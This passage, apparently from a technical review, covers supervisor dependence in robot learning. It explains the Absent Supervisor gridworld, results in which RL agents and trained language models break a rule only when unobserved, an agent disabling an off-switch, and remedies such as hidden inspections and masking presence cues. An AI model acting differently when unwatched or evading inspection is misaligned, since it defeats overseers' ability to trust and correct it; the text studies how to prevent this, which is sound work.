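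In the plug example, the robot does better if it can see the supervisor. Suppose someone supervises 80% of the attempts. Without a cue, the robot settles on the sloppy grasp, which averages 0.76 against 0.70 for the careful one but always fails when the robot is alone. With a cue, the robot can use the sloppy grasp when someone is there to straighten the plug, and the careful grasp otherwise. Its average rises to 0.90, and its autonomous success rate rises from zero to 70%. This still counts as supervisor dependence, but hiding the cue would lower both figures.

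A cue does harm when the supervisor enforces a rule that nothing enforces in their absence.

### The Absent Supervisor environment

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of whether a program behaves differently when it is supervised. The program moves across a grid towards a goal, earning 50 points for arriving and losing 1 for every step. A yellow tile lies on the short path, and the program loses 30 points for stepping on it if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The supervisor is present in a random half of the attempts, and the program can observe whether the supervisor is there. The designers want the program to go around the tile every time, so they also keep a hidden score that subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is present.

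Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives the value of each path. The short one is worth 47, or 17 with the penalty, and the nine-step detour is worth 41. Three policies are then possible:

| Policy | Reward with supervisor | Reward without | Average reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the detour | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
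| Always cross the tile | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
| Cross only when unsupervised | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |

The policy that breaks the rule only when unsupervised earns the most reward in training. A program that could not perceive the supervisor would have to choose between the first two policies. Crossing would earn it 47 − 30p on average, where p is the fraction of the time the supervisor is present, so the detour is better if p is more than one fifth. In this environment, hiding the cue would have been enough to make the program take the detour. But if the supervisor were present only a tenth of the time, crossing would earn 44 on average, and the program would cross even when supervised.

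Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C (on-policy) and Rainbow (off-policy), for a million steps each. Both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. In the off-switch game, only A2C learned to disable the switch. Off-policy learning can be unaffected by a supervisor who changes the program's actions, but in the first task the supervisor changes the reward, which both algorithms are built to maximise.

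These algorithms are old, but the behaviour they learned follows from the rewards, so better algorithms should learn it too. Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced this behaviour in the same environment with another algorithm. However, ordinary training did not produce anything similar in a more varied game, where the program stopped exploring once it had learned the task its supervisor wanted.

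In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the environment into text and tested four language models from 2025 on it, with no training on the task. All four tended to take the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged 28.1 in reward and 13.4 in hidden score, fairly close to the 32 and 17 of a program that always crosses the tile. This is weak evidence about supervision, because the instructions did not mention the rewards and the models had no reason to think that the supervisor mattered.

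Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models with reinforcement learning. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. The researchers attribute the gap to a failure of exploration, in which a model settles on the short path before it discovers the safe one. That may be right for the smallest models, whose hidden scores stayed near zero. But if the supervisor was present half the time, as in the original, a model that always crossed the tile could not average a reward of more than 32. The largest model must therefore have taken the detour in most supervised attempts, and its two scores are close to the 44 and 29 of the policy that crosses only when unsupervised. The team ended this run before learning levelled off, so the final scores might have been different.

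### Cues on a real robot

A real robot seldom receives a labelled signal that a supervisor is present, but it may have several indirect ones. Its cameras may show the operator or the *leader arm*, a second arm that the operator moves and the robot copies. Its force sensors register the push when a person guides it by hand. A policy that receives its own recent movements as input may also infer who is in control, because people move with their own rhythm, such as the hesitation after a takeover that *ROVE* describes.

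Some recordings include a person on purpose. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for training robots to work around people, includes video from a camera between the robot's two arms that films both the human and the shared workspace. A robot meant for joint work needs this view, so its designers can't crop the person out.

In imitation learning, a cue can affect the policy even when it has no effect on what the robot's actions lead to. Suppose the supervisor's hand enters the picture at every takeover, and the supervisor always backs a jammed plug off the rim. In the recordings, the arm then backs off when a hand is visible and pushes forward otherwise. A network that learns this rule fits the data as well as one that recognises the jam. But when the robot works alone, no hand appears, so a network relying on the hand keeps pushing a jammed plug.

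De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this kind of problem *causal confusion* in 2019. Their example was a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings that show the dashboard can predict braking from the light without learning to look for pedestrians. Covering the dashboard can make the network drive better, even though it has less information. The brake light and the supervisor's hand are both misleading because they appear only after a person has decided what to do.

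### How much robots rely on irrelevant cues

Direct evidence on whether robots learn to treat a supervisor's presence as a cue is hard to find. The obvious experiment would be to train one policy with the operator in view and another with the operator out of view, then test both with no operator present. The closest studies varied lighting, objects and camera positions instead.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, define the problem with *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. They divide everything that shapes an image into factors u, which determine the right action, and factors v, which have no influence on it. The training data contain a spurious correlation if

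I(a; v) > 0

that is, if knowing v helps to predict the action a. In the plug example, v is whether a hand is visible. When Wu and colleagues moved a patch of light in the scene, the performance of OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, dropped by 36%. Moving a drawer handle reduced it by 32%.

Such drops could mean only that an unfamiliar picture confused the policy. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, used a test that can distinguish this confusion from a learned reliance on the camera view. In simulation, they trained a policy on one group of tasks filmed only from the left and another filmed only from the right, then swapped the views. The policy never completed the task it was told to do, and it scored 0.73 on a measure of how far it instead carried out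 the tasks associated with the view in training. It had learned to choose its task partly from the camera angle, even though it also received a verbal instruction.

A supervisor could plausibly have the same effect, since a person at the table changes the picture at least as much as a patch of light does. But Kim and colleagues made view and task perfectly correlated, whereas in most training sessions the supervisor is also in view while the robot works well, which weakens the link between the person and any particular action. The risk is greatest when the person, or part of them, comes into view only to intervene.

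### Rewards that nobody reports

In the Absent Supervisor environment, the program receives no penalty for crossing the tile unsupervised. The supervisor still objects to the crossing but is not there to penalize it. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) uses a model, the *Monitored Markov Decision Process*, that distinguishes this case from one in which the tile is harmless.

The model adds a *monitor* to the usual environment. The environment produces a reward r_E at every step, and the monitor determines whether the robot receives its value or the symbol ⊥, which means that the reward was unobservable. The monitor has its own state, which the robot's actions can change, for example by pressing a button that makes rewards visible. The monitor can also give a positive or negative reward of its own. If the monitor always shows r_E, gives no reward of its own and never changes state, the model reduces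 to an ordinary Markov decision process.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who rewards a robot and then leaves. The robot no longer sees any reward, but its task is the same, because the human would give the same rewards if present.

In the tile example, the computer would store ⊥ for an unsupervised crossing instead of a penalty of 0. The only evidence about the tile would then come from supervised crossings, which carry a penalty of 30. A robot that assumed the same penalty for unsupervised crossings would value the short path at 17 whether or not it was supervised, and would always take the detour. It would also gain nothing by moving out of the supervisor's sight, since it would assume the penalty still applied there.

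This works only if the robot sometimes observes the relevant reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem hopeless if, for instance, rewards are never observable. A robot that had crossed the tile only when unsupervised would have to estimate the penalty for crossing it from similar situations. The network making these estimates should not receive the presence cue as an input, because it could then learn one estimate for supervised attempts and produce arbitrary ones for unsupervised attempts.

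Frye and Feige (2019), in *Parenting*, tried a related approach in which the program learns nothing from the supervisor's absence, because nothing it does unsupervised enters the training. A "parent" says which of two actions or short recordings is better, and the program trains its policy directly to predict these preferences. They trained it with 50 questions in a version of the environment where the supervisor was always present and stepping on the tile carried a penalty of 10, and then removed the supervisor. In 100 repetitions, the program never stepped on the tile. It took the best path in 96 of them and ran into a wall in the other four, because it had never seen the environment without a supervisor. The parent was also a program, and it gave perfect answers, so the experiment shows that the principle works but not how well it would work with a person.

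Another option is to provide the missing feedback. Gallego gave language models a one-bit warning whenever they did something dangerous, even when the supervisor was absent. After every three attempts, the model used the warnings to rewrite a set of instructions for itself. In all three runs with Gemini 3 Flash, the model ended up always taking the detour, whereas fixed instructions typically gave a hidden score of 17. Results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are less clear, because Gallego's text gives a hidden score of 41 and the results table gives a median of 25. When at least a fifth of harmless steps also triggered a warning, the hidden score fell from 41 to 17.

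For a robot arm, the equivalent would be to film the unsupervised attempts and apply the same penalties after someone has watched the recordings. Part of the reward may already be independent of the supervisor. With an image classifier like that of Luo, Xu and colleagues, a success earns the same reward whether or not a supervisor is present. The penalties and help that come with interventions still depend on the supervisor's presence.

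### Hiding or randomising the cue

The simplest way to remove a visual cue is to seat the operator outside the camera's view. If the recordings already exist, a team can paint the person out. Wu and colleagues do something similar with the objects a robot has to handle. They mark an object in the first frame, track it through the rest with software, and fill in the gap left by removing it. The same tools should work on a hand or a leader arm. To remove the other cues, the designers could withhold force readings or the record of recent movements from the policy, though it would perform worse if the task requires them.

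Masking can fail because some other cue survives. Leike and colleagues point out that observations unavoidably contain cues that correlate with supervision, even without an explicit signal. A painted-out hand may leave a blur that is just as informative. If the team also paints out random patches where there was no hand, the policy can infer much less from a blur.

Painting every person out of the training images could also produce a robot that fails to brake for bystanders. It would be safer to hide only what distinguishes a supervisor from anyone else, such as the controller in their hand.

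Hiding the cue also does not change the consequences, so the outcome depends on how often the supervisor is present (p). In the grid, the robot behaves well if p is above 0.2, but in the plug example, a high p favours the sloppy grasp. A team that hides the supervisor should therefore work out which behaviour training favours on average.

Randomly varying the supervisor's presence is a good remedy in imitation learning. If the hand is in view as often during ordinary stretches as during corrections, it no longer predicts the action, and I(a; v) falls to zero. The supervisor could rest a hand beside the robot arm while it is working well, and make some corrections from out of view. In reinforcement learning, random presence can have the opposite effect. Leike and colleagues made the supervisor's presence random so that the program would experience both cases, which also allowed it to learn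 to behave differently in each.

Uncertainty about whether anyone is watching does help in reinforcement learning. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections, modelled on the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can never be sure they are unobserved. If a hidden inspector checks a share q of the attempts that appear unsupervised, crossing the tile in those attempts earns 47 − 30q on average. The detour is better once the inspector checks more than one in five of them. A larger penalty would reduce the number of inspections needed, but the robot must still be unable to detect them.

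### Training the policy to ignore the cue

If a team can't remove a cue, it can train the policy to act the same regardless of the cue. Kim and colleagues do this for camera views and other visual conditions, using two networks that each compress a video clip into a list of numbers. The first learns to give the same output for versions of a clip that differ in, for example, camera angle or surroundings. The second learns to represent the visual conditions by training on different clips that share them. The policy learns to predict the first network's output for the next few frames, and chooses its actions from this prediction and a summary of the current image. Training discourages the summary from containing the information that the second network represents.

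In the test with swapped views, the method raised success from zero to 0.58 and cut the reliance on the view from 0.73 to 0.05. On another set of simulated tasks with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, success averaged 69.1%, compared with 38.2% for a policy with the same architecture and the same extra training images. Ignoring the irrelevant factors barely lowered success under normal conditions, where the rates were 81.6% and 82.0%. But the method removes only the kinds of variation that its designers include in the paired clips. To make a policy ignore supervisors, they would need clips of the same movement with and without a supervisor in view.

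Wu and colleagues leave the policy as it is and correct its choices while the robot works. At each step, they run the policy on the camera image o and on a copy ô with the target objects painted out. The robot then chooses its action with probability proportional to

π(a | o) × (π(a | o) / π(a | ô))^α

where α sets the strength of the correction. If an action is just as likely with the plug painted out, the plug can't have been the reason for it. Suppose the policy gives pushing a probability of 0.6 and backing off 0.4, and with the plug painted out the figures are 0.7 and 0.3. With α = 1, the products are 0.51 for pushing and 0.53 for backing off, so backing off becomes slightly more likely.

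Across nine simulated tasks, the correction raised the average success rate of OpenVLA from 16.8% to 25.3%, and that of the stronger π0 from 63.9% to 69.6%. The correction requires no retraining, but it can only amplify what the policy has already learned about the objects. If the policy never learned what a jammed plug looks like, painting out the plug will hardly change its output, so the correction will have little effect.

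A third possibility is to remove the demonstrations that taught the misleading rule. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how each demonstration affects the policy's success without retraining it each time. They run the trained policy a number of times and give each attempt a result R of 1 for success or −1 for failure. For each demonstration, they calculate how much giving it more weight in training would have raised the probability of the actions the robot took. The demonstration's score is the average of

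R × (effect on the actions taken)

over all the attempts. A demonstration that made the actions in failed attempts more likely gets a low score, and the team can drop it. On a set of simulated tasks, less than a third of the data, chosen in this way, was enough to match the best existing policies. Agia and colleagues also report that the method isolated spurious correlations in experiments with real robots, without anyone having to identify the misleading cue beforehand.

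To detect reliance on presence cues, the test attempts would have to take place without the supervisor. If the hand were still in view, a robot following the rule "back off when you see a hand" would succeed, and the demonstrations that taught it the rule would score well. The method also needs some good demonstrations to keep. If the hand is visible in every recorded correction, dropping those recordings removes both the cue and the only examples of the correction.

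Leike and colleagues suggested, but did not test, adding a penalty to reinforcement learning for mutual information between the program's actions and the supervisor's presence. In their environment, if a program crosses the tile only when unsupervised, its path shows whether the supervisor was there, which is exactly one bit of information. That program earns 3 points more than one that always takes the detour, so a penalty of more than 3 points per bit would make the detour score higher. Ruling out programs that cross only occasionally when unsupervised would require a penalty of a little over 6 points per bit.

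The penalty makes the program consistent, but the rewards determine which consistent behaviour it learns. If the supervisor were present in only one attempt in ten, always crossing the tile would average 44 and incur no penalty, while the detour would earn 41. The program would then learn to break the rule every time, whether or not the supervisor was present.

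## What the supervisor knows and how the supervisor moves

A robot that copies a person can come to depend on them even if it never sees them and they never rescue it. The person at the controls often acts on information the robot lacks, such as a view of the whole room. They also have habits of movement, like pausing after a takeover, that come from the controls or their own body rather than the task. Demonstrations reflect both, and a policy that imitates them can pick up either.

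### The imitation gap

Suppose a mobile robot has to leave a room through one of two doors, and only one of them is open. The robot's camera can't see the doors from the starting point, but a short detour would bring them into view. The operator stands where both doors are visible and always drives the robot straight to the open one. The robot turns left in half of the recordings and right in the other half, from the same camera image. The policy that best fits this data gives each turn a probability of 0.5, so without the operator the robot heads for the wrong door half of the time. The robot should take the detour first, but no recording shows it doing so because the operator could already see the doors.

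Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the expert's policy and the best copy of it the *imitation gap*. Let f(s) be what the robot observes in situation s. They prove that the best possible copy, on observing o, acts according to

π_copy(o) = the average of π_h(s) over all situations s with f(s) = o

where common situations count for more. Whatever only the operator knew disappears in the average. If the left door is open in 70% of the recordings, the copy goes left 70% of the time and finds the open door in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of attempts. Always going left would succeed in 70%, and looking first would succeed every time. A policy that outputs a single steering command instead of probabilities may do worse still, because the average of a left turn and a right turn leads to the wall between the doors.

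More recordings would not change these figures. With DAgger, the supervisor gives answers for situations the policy reaches by itself, so the robot would learn to turn back from a closed door. But at the starting point, the supervisor would still answer with the open door and never with "go and look".

Reinforcement learning can discover the value of looking, because the reward depends on whether the robot gets out. But it may take a very long time to find a complicated solution by trial and error. Weihs and colleagues built a game called Poisoned Doors in which neither approach works alone. A program faces four doors. The first opens with a ten-symbol code, which never changes, and gives a reward of 1. The other three open freely. One of them, chosen at random each time, gives 2, and the other two give −2. The expert knows which door gives 2 and opens it. A program that copies the expert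 has to guess among the three, and averages

(2 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −2/3

The first door is the best choice for a program without the expert's knowledge. In the experiments, the imitation methods, including DAgger, ended with scores near −2/3. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to avoid the three risky doors but never found the code, so it scored 0. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning, a common approach, made matters worse because the program first had to unlearn its guessing.

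The method Weihs and colleagues propose, ADVISOR, decides in each situation how far to trust imitation. It trains the policy to minimise

w(s) × imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) × reinforcement learning loss

To set the weight w, the computer trains an auxiliary policy that only imitates and has only the robot's observations. If even this policy cannot predict the expert's action, the expert is probably using information that the robot lacks. The weight is

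w = e^(−αd)

where α is a constant and d measures how far the auxiliary policy's prediction is from the expert's choice. Above a cut-off for d, the weight is zero. When the expert always takes one particular action, d is −ln p, where p is the probability the auxiliary policy gives to that action. At the start of the two-door task, p is 0.5 and d is 0.69. With α at 5, w is about 0.03, so the reward decides what the robot learns there. Further on, where the robot can see the open door and p is 0.98, w is about 0.90 and the robot copies the operator.

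ADVISOR's average reward in Poisoned Doors approached 1. The program probably learned from reward to avoid the three risky doors, and then learned through imitation to enter the code, which it could copy exactly because the code is always the same.

Another test closely resembles the two-door task. A program has to cross a dark maze with lava in it, and can switch on the lights. The expert can find its way in the dark, so it never uses the switch, and programs that imitated it didn't learn to use the switch either. ADVISOR learned from reward to switch on the lights and then copied the expert's route. In the ordinary version of the maze, the lights are already on and the program can see enough to follow the expert, so plain copying did almost as well as ADVISOR.

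Weihs and colleagues gave every method 50 training runs with different settings on most of the tasks, so lucky tuning is unlikely to explain the results. But the tasks were simple grid games, and the experts were programs. A human supervisor who intervenes only occasionally would give the auxiliary policy far fewer examples for estimating what the robot can predict.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

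A policy that remembers its past actions can make a further mistake. In every recording of the two-door task, an operator who has begun to turn left knows that the left door is open, so a network can learn that a left turn means the left door is open. When the robot works alone, it may turn left by chance. The policy then treats the robot's own turn like an operator's, as evidence that the left door is open, and the robot drives on.

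Ortega and colleagues analysed this problem in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021), which calls such errors "auto-suggestive delusions". The size of the error follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the operator makes a series of small steering movements, and each one independently has a 90% chance of being towards the open door. After one movement to the left, the probability that the left door is open rises from 0.5 to 0.9. After two, it is

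0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99

If the robot made the same two movements without any information about the doors, the probability would still be 0.5. A network that treats its own movements like the operator's produces a near-certain estimate without any evidence.

The remedy is to treat the robot's own actions as causes of what happens next but not as evidence of what was already true. Ordinary demonstrations can't teach a network this distinction, because someone who knew the answer chose every action in them. DAgger's data can teach it, because when the robot turns left by itself, the supervisor tells it to turn back in half of the cases, and the network learns that its own left turn is no evidence about the door. The robot then correctly remains uncertain, but it still hasn't learned to look. Removing past actions from the policy's input may not be enough, because a sequence of camera images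 also shows which way the robot has been moving.

### Showing the supervisor only what the robot sees

A team can also close the gap by taking away the supervisor's extra information. The most direct evidence on real robots comes from Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*. They trained small wheeled robots to push 28 blocks into a hole in the middle of a square arena 3.5 metres across. Each robot runs its own copy of the policy and doesn't communicate with the others. It chooses its speed and direction five times a second, using about the last second of images from a front camera with a 120-degree view.

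A practised operator gave the demonstrations by driving one robot with a joystick. The training set for each policy held 20,000 pairs of images and commands, or about an hour of driving. Of these, 6,000 came from a robot alone in the arena, 12,000 from a robot among nine others, and 2,000 from recoveries after getting stuck. The nine other robots were either parked or moving under an earlier policy.

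At first, the operator watched the whole arena directly. Matsumoto and colleagues then collected new demonstrations in which the operator saw only the live video from the robot's own camera. They kept the amount of each kind of data the same. Every policy they tested that was trained on the second set delivered substantially more blocks per unit of time than its counterpart trained on the first. The scores are averages over three runs with real robots.

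Matsumoto and colleagues attribute the improvement to the smaller difference between what the operator and the policy see. An operator who sees the whole arena can turn the robot towards a block behind it, and the recording then contains a turn with no visible reason. An operator who sees only the camera video has to turn the robot to find the next block, so searching becomes part of the demonstration. Matsumoto and colleagues accept that such demonstrations may look less efficient from above, but the policies learned more from them.

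With the operator still watching the whole arena, Matsumoto and colleagues tripled the data to 60,000 pairs. This helped the policy trained among parked robots when 20 robots shared the arena, but the policy trained among moving robots gained little.

The parked robots also gave better training data than the moving ones. In tests with ten robots, the difference was statistically significant both when the operator saw the whole arena (p = 0.027) and when they saw only the video (p = 0.005). With the full view, robots trained among parked ones travelled 10.5 metres on average by the end of the task, compared with 8.0 metres for the others, which often got stuck in traffic jams. Matsumoto and colleagues suspect that moving robots make the demonstrations less consistent. The operator's extra information can't fully explain the difference, since it remained with the restricted view.

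These significance tests compare parked with moving robots, not the two views. One operator also recorded all the demonstrations for the task, so practice may have improved the later set. The experiment is still close to the comparison that the definition of supervisor dependence requires, because the robots, the task and the amount of data stayed the same while the way of supervising changed.

Weihs and colleagues had found a similar effect in a simulated game where a program searches a grid for a goal. They varied how far the program and its expert could see. Copying the expert worked almost as well as possible when both saw equally far, and much worse when the expert saw only slightly further. But the biggest differences in view did not always produce the worst policies.

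### Matching memory as well as vision

In *Open-TeleVision*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) built the matching view into the controls. The operator wears a headset that shows live stereo video from a camera on a humanoid robot's head, and the camera turns with the operator's head. The policy learns to control the robot's neck as well as its arms and hands. In the two-door problem, the operator would have to look for the open door, and the robot could learn to look by copying them.

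A robot that sees the same view as its operator still lacks the operator's memory. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, robots sorted red and green drink cans into separate boxes. A robot with five-fingered hands put 88% of the cans in the right box. One with simple grippers picked up 87% of the cans but put only 60% in the right box. Its gripper hid most of the can from the camera, so the colour was hard to see by the time the robot had to choose a box. According to Cheng and colleagues, the policy effectively had about one second of memory and probably no longer had the colour in memory. An operator watching the same video would still remember it. The box-pushing policy has a similar limit, whereas its operator can remember a block that left the picture ten seconds ago.

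A team can deal with this by giving the policy a longer memory, or by asking the operator to act as if they had forgotten. For example, the operator could tilt the can towards the camera before choosing a box. This takes an extra second, but it lets the robot see a reason for its choice.

### Does a restricted view spoil the demonstrations?

One objection is that people work badly when they can't see properly, and Cheng and colleagues' own user study supports it. Four people did the tasks once with stereo video and once with ordinary video from a single camera. With ordinary video, their average success rate fell from 100% to 71% for inserting cans into a container and from 100% to 50% for unloading tubes from a box. They also slowed down, taking 85 seconds instead of 58 for the cans. The sample is very small, but all four people did worse at both tasks.

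However, the study varied the quality of the operator's view and did not compare operators who see what the robot sees with operators who see more. The robot had both cameras in either case, so operators with ordinary video lacked depth information that the policy could use. The policy also did worse on most parts of the tasks when Cheng and colleagues gave it only one of the two images. A good match between what the operator and the robot see can therefore come from improving the operator's view or adding a camera to the robot, as well as from restricting the operator's view.

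Operators can also do better when they see less. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, asked 18 novices to put a mug in a box with a simulated robot hand. Six saw the hand as it was. Another six saw only 11 coloured points at its fingertips and joints, so the hand no longer hid the mug. The last six saw the same points, but only those on the thumb and index finger were coloured. Each person made 100 attempts.

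Yamaguchi and colleagues then trained two kinds of policy on the successful demonstrations. The first received a three-dimensional scan of the scene and the position of the robot's joints. The second received the positions of the 11 points, plus two points on the mug. Each training run used 100 demonstrations, so a group with more successes had no advantage in quantity. The policy results below are success rates within 20 seconds, averaged over five training runs:

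| What the novices saw | Successful demonstrations out of 600 | Policy with the scan | Policy with the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real hand | 320 | 48% | 56% |
| All points in colour | 352 | 54% | 54% |
| Thumb and index finger in colour | 441 | 46% | 57% |

The last group's demonstrations gave the worst results when the policy received the scan and the best when it received the points, so the value of a demonstration depended on what the policy could observe. But the results don't support a simple rule that the supervisor and the policy should see the same thing. Switching the policy from the scan to the points didn't improve the results from the second group's demonstrations, even though that group had seen the same points. The first group never saw the points, but the switch improved the results from its demonstrations by about nine percentage points.

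With six people in each group, differences in individual skill could also explain some of this. Policies trained on demonstrations from four experts who saw the real hand succeeded 62% and 70% of the time, more often than those trained on any novice group's demonstrations. The policy with the points also had an unrealistic advantage, because the simulation gave it almost the exact place to look for the mug.

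These studies suggest that restricting the operator's view is worthwhile when the extra information changes what the operator decides to do, as in the box-pushing arena. If the information only helps the operator move accurately, removing it makes the demonstrations worse for little benefit. A team can test which case applies by recording an hour of demonstrations with each view and comparing how the resulting policies perform without an operator.

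Safety is another reason for someone to watch the whole scene, but that person needn't be the demonstrator. In *ROVE*, one person watches the humanoid and decides when to take over, while another controls it through a headset. If the second person were in another room and saw only the robot's video, the policy could neither see them nor copy decisions based on a wider view than the robot's.

### Habits of movement

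Even operators who see exactly what the robot sees will pause, tremble and overshoot. In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm on 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks by seven operators. When the policy copied the operators' actions ten times a second, it learned very small, dithering movements. A hand moves so little in a tenth of a second that tremor and hesitation can make up much of the recorded action. The researchers therefore trained the policy to predict the arm's change in position over several steps, and adjusted the number of steps to how much the arm was moving. This raised the success rate for putting a bottle in a bowl from 3% to 45%.

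Differences between operators cause another problem. If one person moves the arm to the left of an obstacle and another to the right, both demonstrations are good, but the average of the two paths runs into the obstacle. Jang and colleagues trained a policy on 1,000 demonstrations of the bottle task alone, and it succeeded in only 5% of attempts. They think using several robots and operators probably made the task harder to learn. Matsumoto and colleagues had one operator record all the demonstrations for a task to avoid such differences, but their robots may then have learned that person's habits.

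Operators who choose their own tasks may also bias the data by mostly recording those they find easy. Jang and colleagues fixed their list of 100 tasks beforehand, which limits this bias.

### Hesitant interventions

Interventions are especially likely to contain bad habits, because the operator has to take over a robot in an awkward position. They can still be worth copying. Jang and colleagues' arm succeeded at the bottle task 53% of the time when half of its training episodes came from sessions with interventions, compared with 27% when it was trained on a set of the same size containing only ordinary demonstrations.

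*ROVE* found the opposite with a humanoid. Its operators control the whole body and both hands without feeling what the robot touches, which adds to their hesitation after a takeover. When the researchers trained a policy to copy all the human actions in the interventions, it became hesitant too, and did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations. Copying interventions therefore seems to help when people can control the robot smoothly, but may do harm when they can't.

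*ROVE* handles this with a value function that favours the better recoveries in the data. Each step costs 1, so a slow recovery has a lower value than a quick one. Ordinary training would fit the value of a situation to the average of what followed. *ROVE* instead minimises

|τ − 1[x < 0]| × x²

where x is the observed result minus the current estimate, and 1[x < 0] is 1 when the result is worse than the estimate and 0 otherwise. With τ above 0.5, results better than the estimate count for more. Suppose half of the recoveries from a certain position take 100 steps and half take 300 because the operator hesitates. The average value is −200, but with τ at 0.9 the estimate is −120. A recovery of 180 steps then counts as worse than expected, whereas it would have looked better than average. The policy learns which actions count as good and which as bad, and in use the robot generates actions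 of the good kind.

The method also applies a penalty of 500 when the operator stops adapting and begins to make real progress. The robot's mistake and the operator's hesitation both come before this point, so neither gets full credit for the recovery that follows. In a whiteboard-erasing test, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65% to 50%, with the other settings unchanged. The difference is only three attempts out of 20, so it is weak evidence about the exact timing.

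Over three rounds of practice and intervention, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% for erasing the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread in a toaster. The robot also received new data in every round, so these gains measure the effect of the whole process, not of the value function alone.

### Corrections that are reliable in only some directions

A correction can be careful in one respect and careless in another. An operator who lines up a charger with a socket may control its height precisely but hold the wrist at whatever angle is comfortable. *Q-OIL* found that many corrections were no better than the actions they replaced, but a correction that scores no better overall can still be partly right.

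Zhao and colleagues examined corrections to the seven joints of a robot arm plugging in a phone charger. The corrections varied about three times as much in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. Their method, BEE, trains a network to predict both the human's correction and how much it is likely to vary in each joint. It then lets reinforcement learning improve the policy while limiting the average, over all parts of the action, of

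(a_i − â_i)² / σ_i²

where a_i is the policy's action for joint i, â_i is the predicted human action, and σ_i is the predicted spread of the corrections. If the spread is 0.01 for one joint and 0.03 for another, a departure of 0.03 contributes 9 in the first joint and only 1 in the second. The policy has to stay close to the human where people are consistent, and is freer to find something better where they aren't.

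BEE succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% for RLT, a method that uses the same interventions without this distinction. The original policy did worst at hanging a bag of snacks on a rack, where BEE raised the success rate from 0% to 85.0%. Versions of BEE that copied the raw corrections or gave every joint the same weight did much worse on that task. Part of BEE's lead comes from learning faster, since RLT reached 96.7% on the phone charger task with about three times as much practice.

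Consistent corrections can still be wrong. If an operator always approaches the socket from the right because their chair is there, the corrections will hardly vary, and BEE will hold the policy closely to that habit. Training with several operators, which Zhao and colleagues leave to future work, would be one way to expose such habits. A movement that differs from person to person is probably not essential to the task, but one that everybody makes may be essential or may come from the controls they share, so the team would also need to try a different device.

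## Praise and blame from a human teacher as reward

A supervisor can also teach a robot without touching its controls, by watching it and pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The robot chooses all its own actions during training, so it has no rescues to rely on or human movements to copy. The person doesn't need to be able to do the task, which helps when the robot's body is hard to control by hand. But the key presses are the robot's only information about what the task is, and people don't give approval in the way that reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to receive reward.

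### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, examined this problem with TAMER, a method they had introduced in 2008. It works as follows:

1. The person presses a key worth +1 or −1. Several quick presses add up to a stronger signal.
2. People react late, so the computer spreads each press over the robot's recent actions, for example those from 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier.
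3. From these labelled actions, the computer learns R̂(s, a), the feedback to expect for action a in situation s.
4. The robot takes the action with the highest R̂ and ignores whatever feedback might follow later.

Step 4 amounts to a discount factor of 0. Reinforcement learning normally uses 0.9 or more, because an action's main benefit often comes later. Knox and Stone found that when the reward is human approval, a high discount factor can stop a robot from ever finishing its task.

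### Positive circuits

Suppose a mobile robot is ten steps from a door, and the attempt ends when it gets there. The person gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step away. With a discount factor of 0.99, driving straight to the door is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹ ≈ 9.6

Stepping forward and back for ever is worth

(1 − 0.5 × 0.99) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25.4

A robot that adds up praise therefore never reaches the door. Even one step away, it earns 1 by finishing and 24.6 by turning back and repeating the loop. The person would have to press the approval key about 24 extra times on arrival to make finishing worthwhile. With a discount factor of 1, no number of presses would be enough.

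Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit*. The person could break it by punishing steps away almost as strongly as they praise steps forward (by at least 0.97 in this example), but few people give that much blame. Of 46 people who had trained programs with TAMER, 45 gave more praise than blame in total. Those 45 included eight whose programs played Tetris too badly to clear ten lines in a game.

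To test the effect, Knox and Stone took the feedback of 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. They turned each person's feedback into a fixed reward function and trained new programs on it with various discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 programs ended with the worst possible score, and at 0.99, 18 did. Programs with high discount factors collected more predicted praise than those with low ones but did the task worse. The difference came from the discount factor, since the feedback was identical each time.

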